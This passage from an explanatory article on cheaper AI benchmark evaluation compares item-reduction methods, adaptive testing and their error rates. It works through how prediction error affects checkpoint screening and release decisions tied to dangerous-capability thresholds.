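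| Fluid Benchmarking | Up to 98% of items at each checkpoint | Item properties still hold | Only if the item response model is right | May need harder items |
| Comparison of answers (Helm and colleagues) | All but a few questions per task | Models with similar answers have similar scores | No | Can't predict a record score |
| BenchPress | Whole benchmarks | The same few factors still explain the scores | On average, for similar models | Needs several real scores first |

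The methods that save the most assume the new model will behave like earlier ones. Random matrix sampling doesn't make this assumption, but it needs hundreds or thousands of items for a precise score. The advantage of more elaborate prediction methods can also shrink as forms get longer. When Krumdick and colleagues chose all the items in advance instead of adaptively, a plain regression on the answers overtook their item response model at 1,024 items.

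An adaptive test can add items when a new model's estimated ability lies outside the range of the reference models. In that case, the algorithm in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* finds about 50 more items near the limit of what the new model can do, tries each reference model on them 40 times and then re-estimates the new model's ability. Repeated attempts can detect a small chance of success. If no reference model ever succeeds on an item, though, the results show that the item is very hard but not how hard it is.

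### Screening and release decisions

Suppose a method has an average absolute error of 5 points, typical of the figures above. If the errors follow a normal curve, the standard error is about 6.3 points, and one estimate in 20 will be more than 12 points off.

That can be good enough for screening. If two checkpoints really differ by 15 points and their errors are independent, the method will put them in the right order about 95% of the time. If they differ by 2 points, it will be right only 59% of the time, but choosing the slightly worse of two similar checkpoints does little harm.

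A release decision often depends on whether one model's score is above or below a fixed limit. Suppose a lab adds safeguards to any model that scores above 50% on a test of dangerous capabilities, and the new model's true score is 54%. With a standard error of 6.3 points, the estimate would fall below the limit 26% of the time. With 2,000 items drawn at random from 10,000, the standard error is 1.0 point and that chance is less than one in 10,000.

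Real prediction errors may be worse than this calculation suggests because they aren't independent from one model to the next. A method that learned from weaker models will probably underestimate every stronger one, which is the dangerous direction here, and rerunning it won't correct the error. The method can have a low average error over dozens of ordinary models and still be far off for an unusual model that is up for release.

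A lab can use both approaches in turn. To choose among 20 checkpoints, it could run each on the same 50 items, keep the best three, and run those on a new random form of 2,000 items. This takes 7,000 runs instead of the 40,000 needed to give every checkpoint 2,000 items. The three finalists still get unbiased scores with valid intervals, as long as the lab excludes the first 50 answers from those scores.
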